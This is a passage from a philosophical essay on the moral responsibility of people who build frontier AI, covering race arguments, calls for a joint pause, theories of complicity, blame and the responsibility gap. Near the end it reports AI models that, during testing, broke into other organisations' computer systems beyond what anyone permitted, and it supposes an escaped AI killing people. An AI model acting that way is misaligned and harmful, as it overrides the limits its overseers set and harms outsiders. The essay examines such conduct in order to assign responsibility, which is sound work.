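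Honest founders face a similar problem even if money doesn't influence them. Suppose ten groups independently consider starting a laboratory that would add a point of risk, and each has a one in five chance of wrongly concluding that it would reduce the risk. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake and goes ahead is nearly 90%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Founders who find that other well-informed people with the same worries have decided against starting a laboratory should take that as evidence that their own estimate is too favourable.

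### Lowering the total by adding a danger

Suppose the laboratory has estimated correctly that the risk is 20% with it and 21% without it. Of those 20 points, perhaps 12 come from its rivals' models and eight from its own. The laboratory has made everyone safer on balance, but it has done so by exposing them to an 8% risk from its own models.

Suppose a gang wants Oscar dead and has found a marksman who never misses, but offers you the job first. You would miss half the time, and the gang would give up if you did, so taking the job would halve the danger to Oscar. If there is truly no other way to help him, it seems too strict to say, as some people would, that you may not shoot at an innocent man even if others plan to kill him and your taking the job would improve his odds. Oscar himself would want you to accept. But you would first have to warn him, call the police and try to talk the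 gang out of it. If you simply took the fee without trying any of these, you could not credibly claim to have done it for Oscar.

A careful laboratory that builds transformative AI because others would build it anyway resembles a surgeon whose dangerous operation is the patient's best chance. But the laboratory might be able to remove the danger by persuading the others to stop, and a surgeon usually can't cure a disease that way.

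### Only the race

Carlsmith accepts most of the case against the companies. He thinks the technology they are building has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence, even for people who care only about themselves or the near future, because they too would probably be better off waiting at least a few years while safety improves. He concludes that the only viable justifications rest on the possibility that someone else will build it if these companies don't.

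If he is right, much of the defence depends on replaceability, because Colin can no longer use the cures as his main defence and the race as a backup. But Carlsmith does not think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own. The race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if none raced. Carlsmith argues that it makes sense for a company to act on the policy it wants every company to follow only if the others' decisions are suitably linked to its own, and some competitors say they will race whatever it does.

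This is a good reply to the idea that one company's restraint would guarantee everyone's, but it doesn't show that restraint would have no effect. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because of the danger of extinction, and said so, politicians and the staff of other companies would probably take that danger more seriously. Companies that race only because they fear falling behind might slow down even if the most determined ones did not. An estimate that the risk would rise from 20% to 21% without the careful company has to include these effects, which are easy to leave out.

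Companies also use the race argument to justify more than it supports. Someone else's willingness to build a model can justify building that model, but it hardly justifies building a better one that nobody else can yet build. A company that only wanted a careful developer at the frontier could release models about as capable as its rivals' best ones. "Someone else would build it anyway" is therefore least convincing when the leading company says it, because the others have not built it and some of them will be hurrying to catch up. Amodei can answer that leading gives his company more influence over safety, but then he gives up the claim that it merely does what others would have done.

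Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure.

### Would the rivals really go on?

The excuse also depends on a prediction about what other people will do, which those who use the excuse rarely test. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object that many people in the debate treat superintelligence as a given, when it is a policy outcome that societies can promote or avoid like any other. Companies have some influence over that policy, and if they convince governments that nobody can stop the race, the prediction may come true partly because they made it.

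American accelerators who make this argument most often point to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Even if the paper is right about China's present aims, these could change quickly once America was close to a decisive lead. But that is a reason to seek an agreement early. It also means that "China would build it anyway" is a guess about the future, so an engineer cannot take it for granted.

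Each company's distrust of the others can also keep the race going. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said the company believes "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves," according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. OpenAI's founders had worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, though at most one of them is right.

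### Seeking a joint halt

Suppose the risk is 20% if every company carries on, 21% if only the most careful company stops, and 2% if they all stop until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. The careful company can defend carrying on by saying that this lowers the risk by one percentage point. But a joint halt would lower it by 18. If the company cares enough about the risk to carry on for the sake of one point, it should care far more about achieving a joint halt, and should put a good deal of its money and influence into bringing one about.

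People who say they build dangerous AI only because others would imply that they would stop if the others did, so they should be willing to promise this publicly, on condition that outsiders can check that everyone else has stopped. If their rivals are as determined as the excuse assumes, they lose nothing by promising, because the condition will never be met. If the rivals are less determined, the promise could help end the race. Someone who would carry on after everyone else had stopped has some other reason for building AI, and should defend that reason instead.

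In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop alone, and that people must coordinate to slow the race.

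The letter counts in the signatories' favour, since their excuse is that there is no way to coordinate, and the letter asks for one. But it asks for fairly little. As the commentator Mowshowitz notes with approval in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it calls for preparing ways to coordinate later, not for changing the pace now. This made it easier for people with different views to sign. It also means that someone could sign the letter, go back to training the next model and never support a slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

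In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

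Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once. The second is harder for companies to take alone, and he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

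The New Indian Express reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, then the chief scientist of Google's parent company, all backed the proposal. Their support weakens the excuse for each of them, because none can simply assume that his rivals would race on regardless when they have said publicly that they want to slow down together. They may doubt one another's sincerity, but outside evaluators could test it. The government is a more serious obstacle. President Trump responded that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and argued that casting doubt on AI could help China.

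Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. So his case does not rest on the race alone, although Carlsmith thinks it must. Amodei would apparently want AI development to continue, though more slowly, even if everyone were willing to stop. That position is consistent, but to defend it he has to show that the benefits justify the risk, and what his rivals would do is irrelevant to that part of his case.

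### The pledge to halt

Anthropic once seemed to reject this excuse altogether. According to GovAI, the company's 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In a LessWrong discussion of the later change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether this meant pausing even if other companies did not. One commenter thought it would be odd to read the pledge as containing a silent exception for that case.

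Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge in February. The company explained that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

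Withdrawing a promise is not wrong in itself if keeping it would make the world more dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that saying so openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking them later. Yet the company's argument tends to leave out the pledge's value in influencing rivals. A company that has promised to stop gives its rivals some reason to believe that they could stop too without losing everything to it. Withdrawing the promise removes that reason and makes everyone's claim that the others would carry on a little more accurate.

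The new policy keeps some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation.

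The policy also puts some limits on the company's use of this excuse. Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on such an argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. Anthropic has therefore accepted something close to a duty to seek collective action, though it only has to report its efforts, not show that they were adequate.

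The word "unavoidably" is the weak point, because Anthropic's competitors can make the same calculation and treat Anthropic's models as part of the unavoidable risk. Each company could then truthfully say that it adds little to the danger, even though the companies created it together and could together remove it. To justify calling the risk unavoidable, a company would have to show that it had offered to stop if the others did, and that they had refused.

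## Leaders, employees, investors and advocates in a joint project

Colin does not build transformative AI alone. His chief executive decides what the company will train next, investors pay for the computers, and writers he has never met urge governments not to restrict the work. Complicity is the responsibility a person bears for a wrong by taking part in or assisting what others do. A getaway driver, for example, shares the blame for a bank robbery even though he takes nothing from anyone himself.

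Philosophers disagree about whether a group can itself be morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, much of the argument is about whether groups can have intentions. We can leave the question of group responsibility open, because a company's staff and backers would bear some responsibility even if the company itself could not.

### Doing one's part

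In February 1945 about 1,000 Allied planes bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that just as many would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each of the 8,000 airmen could truthfully say that he made no difference to the number of deaths and had no control over it.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds the airmen accountable anyway. His account rests on what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If I buy the cheese for our picnic and you buy the wine, each of us is having a picnic and not just shopping. In the same way, each airman took part in burning Dresden. For Kutz, anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, whatever difference her own part makes.

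A participant need not care about the group's goal. Kutz imagines a company that sells land mines for wars in poor countries. An engineer there may think only about the control modules he designs, and need not intend that the mines be sold, let alone that they kill civilians. Kutz still counts him as a participant, but a less central one than the vice-president for sales, who cannot do her job without thinking about what the mines do.

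Someone can be accountable "in some form" without being guilty of murder. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that nobody should accuse individual airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret and self-scrutiny that someone at home in Iowa does not. An airman who said he didn't care what happened, because his own bombs had made no difference, would be missing something important.

### How much one contributes

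Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin were interested in hard choices, such as whether aid workers may supply a warlord in order to reach starving people. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a person is complicit only if she voluntarily does something that contributes, or could contribute, to someone else's wrongdoing. She must also know that she is contributing to a wrong or be culpably ignorant of it, but she does not have to share the wrongdoer's purpose.

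How much blame she deserves depends on four things, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

*blame* = (*responsibility* × *badness* × *contribution*) + (*responsibility* × *shared purpose*)

Responsibility here covers how freely a person acted and how much they knew, and badness means how bad the main wrong is. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but he does not act freely, so his responsibility and blame are both zero. A locksmith who knowingly sells the robbers a key only for the money does not share their purpose, but the first half of the formula still applies to him. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which factors can cancel the others.

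The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security makes an essential contribution to a murder if the killing could not realistically have happened without her. A reserve assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential one, because the killing would have depended on him if his partner had failed. It also matters how close the contribution is to the harm, whether the contributor can undo it, and whether she made the plan or only followed it.

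People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals and hold each fully responsible, so five robbers do not split the blame. In an example from *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to what a repressive government later does with it, while consultants who install a system so that the government can track innocent people are co-principals.

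### Sharing the project but not the disaster

The airmen at Dresden had orders to attack the city. AI staff share the aim of building AI, but they have no plan to cause a catastrophe, and hardly any of them intend one. If the wrong in question is a catastrophe, it is hard to see how Kutz could call them intentional participants in it.

Suppose ten friends build an enormous firework and let it off in a crowded square. One pays for the powder, another packs it and a third lights the fuse. They all want a good show, and none of them wants anyone to get hurt. If the firework flies into the crowd, the friend who packed the powder can't excuse herself by saying she only took part in a firework display. The display was wrong because it endangered the crowd for no good reason, and she took part in it on purpose.

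The same is true of AI if building it now exposes everyone to an unjustified risk. The people who build it together share the aim of building it, and together they impose that risk. If a catastrophe followed, they would have to answer for acting recklessly, not for planning a disaster. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, they would score little or nothing for sharing a harmful purpose, but could still score highly on everything else.

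An argument about complicity therefore cannot show that working on AI is wrong, because if the benefits justify the risk, there is no wrong to be complicit in. What a person knows also matters. If the others had told one friend that they were making sparklers, that friend would not share their fault.

### Five people in one project

Assume for now that Colin's company is taking a risk it cannot justify. The chief executive makes the plan, decides how fast the company moves and how much danger it will accept, and is one of the few people who could stop it. Like the vice-president who sells mines, she has to think about what the product will do. She is a co-principal, and hiring more people doesn't make her less responsible.

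Colin works on capabilities. He follows the plan rather than making it, but the plan consists of training models, which is his job, so he is probably a co-principal too. That his company could replace him makes his contribution less essential on Lepora and Goodin's account but makes no difference on Kutz's. A colleague who does identical work may deserve much less blame if managers have hidden the worst test results from her.

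A safety researcher is like a friend who stands beside the firework with a bucket of water. If the display would have gone ahead without her, she has only made it safer. But if the others would have called it off unless somebody brought water, her offer is part of the reason the crowd is in danger. A researcher whose tests allow a company to release a model may be doing work that the release depends on, and research that makes models follow instructions better also makes them easier to sell. Someone who studies how models deceive people and publishes the results probably adds little to the danger, so we can't tell from the word "safety" in a job title how much a person's work adds to it.

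Investors raise a different problem, because one investor's money may make no difference to the outcome. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who collects money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of criminals send small sums that add up to far more than he needs, so no single donation makes a difference to the murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks each donor can still be liable, because she has authorised someone to act on her behalf. If you get another person to pursue a goal for you, you can be liable for what he foreseeably does in pursuing it, even if you did not cause him to do it. A venture capitalist who funds a company so that it will build AI sooner has done something similar, and is responsible for the risks she could expect the company to take.

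The venture capitalist's case is much clearer than that of a teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in every large company. Smith (2014) argues that Kutz misapplies his own theory when he holds shareholders responsible for taking part in particular companies, because they intentionally take part in the stock market rather than in those companies. This is plausible for the teacher, who may not know which companies she owns shares in, but not for the venture capitalist, who picked one. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* takes the stricter view that if I choose to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people, that is my moral problem even if I had no reason to know about it. Perhaps I should then give up my profits to help the victims, but it would be unfair to blame me.

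The writer who only argues for speed may want faster AI more than Colin does, but she contributes only by changing what other people do. She contributes nothing if nobody reads her essays, but if one of them persuades a senator to drop a safety law, she may contribute more than most engineers. The senator could have checked her argument and rejected it, which makes the senator more responsible but does not excuse the writer. Her main duty is to check her facts carefully. People need to hear the case for speed to judge it, so we should be slow to blame a writer who makes it honestly and turns out to be wrong.

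### Where the accounts disagree

Kutz thinks a person can be complicit without making any difference. Lepora and Goodin require a contribution, but they also count potential contributions, which narrows the difference between the two accounts. If an engineer spends a year on a model that her company then abandons, she can be complicit in the company's risk-taking on both accounts, since the company might have used her work.

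If her method could never have worked, Kutz would still say that she did her part in the project, but Lepora and Goodin would say that she was not complicit, because she could not have added to the danger. Although her attitude is no better than her colleagues', it seems odd to hold her accountable for a risk that her work could not have increased.

The accounts also disagree about outsiders. A university mathematician might publish a much faster way to train models because she enjoys the problem. She knows that AI companies will use it, but she is not doing her part in anyone's plan. Kutz would probably not count her as complicit, just as he denies that motorists intentionally take part in a collective act of pollution. Lepora and Goodin would count her as complicit, and they might blame her a good deal, since her method might speed up AI more than a hundred engineers could.

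Lepora and Goodin are more convincing here. If the mathematician knows that her work will help others take an unjustified risk, she has a reason not to publish it, whether or not she belongs to their team. We could widen Kutz's principle to cover everyone who knowingly contributes to a harm, but it would then cover every motorist, and we would still have to ask how much each person contributed.

### Doing good inside a harmful company

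Carlsmith thinks a person could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good, as long as her own work helped. Similarly, a doctor in a brutal prison may do a great deal of good even though the prison ought to close.

Carlsmith admits that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect by default to do harm. Her particular work can outweigh this, though she has to allow for her own bias in judging whether it does. Even if it does, the work could still be morally impermissible. On that question, Carlsmith relies on a fairly strong intuition, rather than an argument, that some people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger, are right to do safety work at AI companies.

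Lepora and Goodin reach a similar conclusion about aid workers, with a condition. They think helping a warlord may be the lesser evil if people would otherwise starve, but that the aid worker should admit she is contributing to a wrong and not deny it "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure." Carlsmith largely meets this condition. He writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

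One objection is that people like Carlsmith lend the company credibility. The prison doctor's presence may reassure visitors who would otherwise have asked questions, and outsiders may trust an AI company too much because people well known for worrying about AI work there. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and published his reservations partly to prevent it. That will help with people who read them, but a politician may hear only that he took the job.

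Another objection to joining Anthropic is that it already employs so many of the people who work on AI safety that hiring more could encourage groupthink and make researchers elsewhere reluctant to criticise it. Some of these people might also do more good in government or at a charity. Carlsmith calls this a real concern, but he joined because he thought he could do his work on the character of the company's AI notably better there.

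He also worried that his salary and shares might affect his judgment, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. A commenter on his post complained that he had ignored the option of opposing the company from outside, for instance by campaigning for a treaty. That is not quite fair, because he does discuss efforts to restrain AI development and considers them extremely important. But he thinks that safety research matters too and that employees can support restraint from inside.

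His argument is sound, but it applies to fewer people than it may seem to. A researcher can use it if she has good reason to think that her own work lowers the risk. Colin's own work adds to the risk, so he can use it only if he can show that his company as a whole makes the world safer.

### Coxon and Rotblat

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first." Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

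Coxon asked researchers at the companies whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions." Calling for different conditions asks less of them than resigning. Hubinger and Samuel Marks partly did so when they publicly confirmed some of what he said, and they kept their jobs. Resigning ended Coxon's contribution but could not undo three years of work. Speaking out was more useful than resigning, since his employer could replace him but could not easily answer a warning from someone who had just worked there.

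The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a comparable choice during the Second World War. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and thought the Allies needed one to deter him from using it. Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and Rotblat left. *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. CERN Courier describes it as remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was near defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

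Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled why other scientists stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

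These reasons are not equally good. Ending the war sooner could have justified helping to build the bomb, if the bomb was needed for that, but curiosity could not justify helping to build such a weapon. The scientists who feared for their careers had a weak excuse, because losing a good job is not comparable to being threatened with death.

Rotblat worked on the bomb because of what someone else was doing, and he stopped when that reason no longer applied. People who build AI only because their rivals will have not reached that point, because their rivals are still building it. Rotblat left quietly and did not explain himself publicly until 1985, so his departure gave his colleagues little reason to reconsider, whereas Coxon's departure gave his colleagues a reason while they could still act on it.

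### Worse than tobacco?

In the 2025 argument on LessWrong, Geoffrey Miller wanted outsiders to push AI workers to leave by stigmatising them at least as strongly as people now stigmatise the tobacco industry. He argued that people naturally direct moral judgments at other people rather than at abstract forces such as competition, and that nobody would believe a mother who said a man was endangering her children but refused to condemn him. Miller also thought a decade of polite discussion had failed to slow the companies down. He would offer a way back to anyone who left and told the public what they had seen.

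His comparison with tobacco is strong if we count only expected deaths, as Drake Thomas accepted. A 10% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as tobacco causes in a century at its present rate.

But a tobacco executive is practically certain that her product will kill many of her customers, and she would lose most of her business if they all stopped using it. On the Model Penal Code's scale, she acts knowingly, while most AI developers are reckless at worst. AI may also bring much larger benefits than cigarettes do. But many smokers at least chose to smoke, while almost nobody has agreed to the risk from AI. The comparison therefore does not show that AI workers are worse people than tobacco executives, even if their work turns out to be far more harmful.

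Thomas replied that we should judge people's character by what they believe they are doing. This is mostly right. If one researcher has thought hard and concluded that her work makes extinction less likely, and another expects it to make extinction more likely but enjoys the salary, their characters differ even if they write the same code. But Arthur, who wants a world without humans, also believes that he is improving the world, and we shouldn't think better of him for it. A person can also be at fault for how she came to a belief, as Thomas conceded.

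The reply has also become less useful to the industry. It applies to people who reject the critics' estimates of the danger, but by September 2026 some staff were publicly giving similar estimates themselves. They can still defend their character by saying that their own work reduces the risk, but not by saying that they think there is no risk.

Neither Miller nor his opponents could show whether stigma would work. It might make recruiting harder for companies. But Boaz Barak, one of the people it was meant to influence, said it would not sway him and that radicals often delay the causes they support. Stigma may also drive away the employees who care most about what others think of them, leaving the work to people who care less.

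### Blaming, shaming and punishing

To blame Colin is to judge that he did wrong without a good excuse, and perhaps to resent him or ask him to explain himself. Blame is fair if the critic has good evidence about what he did and knew, has considered his defence, and blames him no more than he deserves. His job title is not enough evidence, because someone with that title may have studied the danger carefully, as Edward did, or avoided reading about it. A critic who owns shares in Colin's company may be right about him, but he can fairly ask why she is still funding it.

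Shaming someone means condemning them publicly so that others will think less of them. It needs stronger evidence because it does more damage and is harder to take back. One participant in the 2025 argument worried that if you call someone evil and turn out to be wrong, you owe them much more than an apology. Shaming can also become disproportionate without anyone intending it. Like Glover's bandits, who each steal only one bean from each villager, 10,000 people who each post one mild insult can together ruin a junior engineer's life. Shaming is fairer when it targets specific acts, such as breaking a safety promise or misleading the public, and the leaders who make the decisions. People who admit a mistake and change course should also be able to recover their reputations.

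Punishment is a matter for courts and must meet a stricter standard. In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, another chapter of his book, Kutz argues that people cannot lead good lives within the law unless they can reasonably predict and control whether it will penalise them. If Colin's work was legal when he did it, a government could not fairly imprison him for it later, however much blame he deserved. It could ban dangerous training runs and punish people who then broke the law, if it proved what each of them had done and known. Such a law should exempt the writer, because jailing people for bad arguments about AI would deter good arguments too. Since no court would exist after human extinction, the law would also have to punish developers for taking the risk, as it already punishes drunk drivers who hit nobody.

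## Responsibility for what one cannot control

Suppose an AI that Colin helped to train escapes from his company's computers and kills a great many people. By then nobody can stop it. He might say it would be unfair to blame him for the deaths, because people are responsible only for what they control and nobody controls this AI.

### The control principle

Colin relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the Control Principle. It holds that we may judge a person morally for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under her control. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. The principle also implies that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways neither controls. If two drivers are equally careful and a dog runs under the wheels of one car,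 its driver is no more to blame than the other.

Colin's argument runs as follows.

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Developers do not control what an uncontrollable AI does.
3. So developers are not responsible for what an uncontrollable AI does.

Holding companies responsible only for what they can control would have the strange result that the worse a company was at controlling its AI, the less it would have to answer for. A company that built a working off switch and forgot to press it would be to blame for the resulting deaths, while one that never worked out how to make an off switch would not.

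### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a pedestrian steps into the road. He lacks control at the moment of the crash, but he had it when he ordered his first drink with his car keys in his pocket. Tracing means explaining his blame for the crash by his blame for that earlier choice. In Miller's terms, he is directly to blame for drinking and derivatively to blame for the crash.

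Developers have control at the start too, when they decide whether to train a model, how capable to make it, what to connect it to and whether to carry on after a worrying test. Colin's second premise is true only once the AI has escaped, because in the months before, he and his colleagues could have chosen not to build it.

Having control at the earlier moment does not make someone responsible unless they also had some knowledge of where the choice might lead. In an example from Beckers, you turn on a light in a hotel room and cause a short circuit. You controlled your hand but could not have known what would happen. The drinker, however, did not need to foresee the particular crash, only the general type of harm, as in Diane's case.

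The philosopher Manuel Vargas imagined a teenager, Jeff, who sets out to become a jerk and succeeds. Decades later, he is cruel to some employees as he lays them off. At fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen those layoffs, but he could have foreseen that a jerk would treat people badly. Training an AI is a little like this, except that developers shape a model's dispositions instead of their own. A developer who rewards a model for getting round obstacles does not need to know which obstacles it will meet to foresee that it may get round them.

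If tracing requires actual foresight, it applies to Colin, who knew the risk, but to Diane only if she foresaw that avoiding the subject might lead to harm. If the harm need only have been reasonably foreseeable, which seemed the more plausible standard for careless people, tracing applies to both.

The comparison with drinking understates developers' responsibility in one way. A drinker's judgment gets worse with each glass, so his decision to have a fifth is less free than his decision to have a first. Developers, by contrast, learn more from each model and get a new chance to stop before they train the next one. If a company says it can no longer stop because its investors would replace its managers, we can trace its lack of control to its decision to take the investors' money on those terms.

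### Does the AI's own choice break the chain?

Colin could say that the AI decided to kill people and he did not. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain of causes. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the gardener's fire is dying down when a passer-by pours petrol on it to burn the shed. On their view, the passer-by, not the gardener, caused the damage.

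Whether an AI can act freely in this sense is open to dispute. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Beckers says that an AI controls whatever it does when its program is running correctly, but the kind of responsibility he defines does not by itself involve blame. A future AI that weighed reasons and made long plans might be harder to dismiss as a free agent.

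Even if the AI's choice was as free as the passer-by's, that helps Colin little, because some people have the job of preventing other people's free choices. In 1962 seven boys from an English youth prison were camping on an island in Poole Harbour. While their three guards slept, they took a yacht and damaged another one. The boys had chosen to do this, but in 1970 the House of Lords held that the government could be liable to the second yacht's owner. The boys could only leave the island by boat, so taking a yacht was the sort of thing the guards were there to prevent. A developer whose safety plan depends on keeping an AI contained is in the guards' position, except that the developer has also shaped the AI's character.

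Parents also shape their children's characters, and we don't usually blame them when a grown child commits murder, but parents ordinarily have no particular reason to expect that. If a couple had a child knowing that any child of theirs had a 15% chance of killing everyone on Earth, we would think them seriously to blame, however freely the child acted.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". When an ordinary machine hurts someone, we can usually hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible, because one of them knew, or could have known, how the machine would behave and could have done something about it. If a kettle explodes, for example, either the manufacturer made it badly or the owner ignored the instructions.

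If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends on what it encounters in use. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer cannot predict or control what such a machine will do, even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. The operator cannot predict or control it either, and we cannot sensibly blame the machine itself, so there is nobody to hold responsible. Matthias did not think that society could solve the problem by giving up learning machines, because they were already too useful.

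The most direct reply traces responsibility back to the decision to release the machine. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows that he can't predict it, and he could have kept the cage shut. Matthias shows that developers may lack control over what a machine does later, but not that they lack control over whether to release it. When they make that decision, they already know about the unpredictability he describes.

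Robert Sparrow (2007) accepted that fully autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He thought a war could be just only if somebody was answerable for the deaths in it, so it was wrong to send a robot to war if nobody could answer for what it did. On this view, the gap is a reason not to build such weapons and does not excuse those who do.

Deborah Johnson (2015) denied that the technology makes a responsibility gap unavoidable. She argued that whether anyone answers for a machine depends on how people design it and what duties they assign, and that people can refuse to accept machines nobody will answer for. Sven Nyholm (2018) pointed out that today's robots mostly work under human supervision, towards goals that people set, so we can hold their supervisors responsible much as we hold an officer responsible for the soldiers he commands. This comparison works well for a self-driving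 car, but less well for an AI that no longer follows human instructions.

Matthias's responsibility gap still exists in some cases. A hospital might test a diagnostic system thoroughly, use it with care and still lose a patient to a mistake that nobody could have expected. No one would be to blame for that death, but the same is true when a patient dies of an unknown reaction to a well-tested drug, and people have long lived with accidents that are nobody's fault. The gap would cover an AI catastrophe only if developers had no reason to expect that they might lose control, and few leading companies, if any, could claim that now.

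### What later developers can call unforeseeable

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' computer systems during testing. Nobody at either company had asked the models to do this. The incidents raise the questions of how much of this was a surprise and what the next developer can still claim not to have expected.

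Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that safety researchers had been giving warnings for years. KQED reported that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm in late June, and the staff on call then decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's own review concluded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had already described both failings in its models' behaviour in documents published with earlier models.

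Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did among hundreds of other alarms, so these admissions do not prove that anyone was negligent. They matter much more for judging later developers, who can no longer call it unforeseeable that a capable model, given a narrow task, might go well beyond what anyone permitted and harm outsiders to finish it. This holds even though the incidents happened at other companies, because the reports are public and anyone who trains similar models has an obvious reason to read them.

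The incidents show that containment can fail, which is the step in the argument for catastrophe that a company has most power to prevent. A developer could fairly reply that breaking into computers is a different type of harm from killing everyone, and that the models were trying to pass tests and showed no wish to hurt people. The incidents are therefore little evidence about whether an AI that escaped for good would destroy humanity. But if one did, a developer that knew of these incidents could not claim that the possibility had never occurred to it.

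### Two laboratories, one disaster

Two hypothetical laboratories, Larch and Maple, train the same kind of model with the same precautions. Each knows its model has a 10% chance of escaping and doing enormous harm, and both go ahead for the same reasons. Larch's model behaves well and helps doctors find new drugs. Maple's model escapes and kills a million people before anyone can shut it down.

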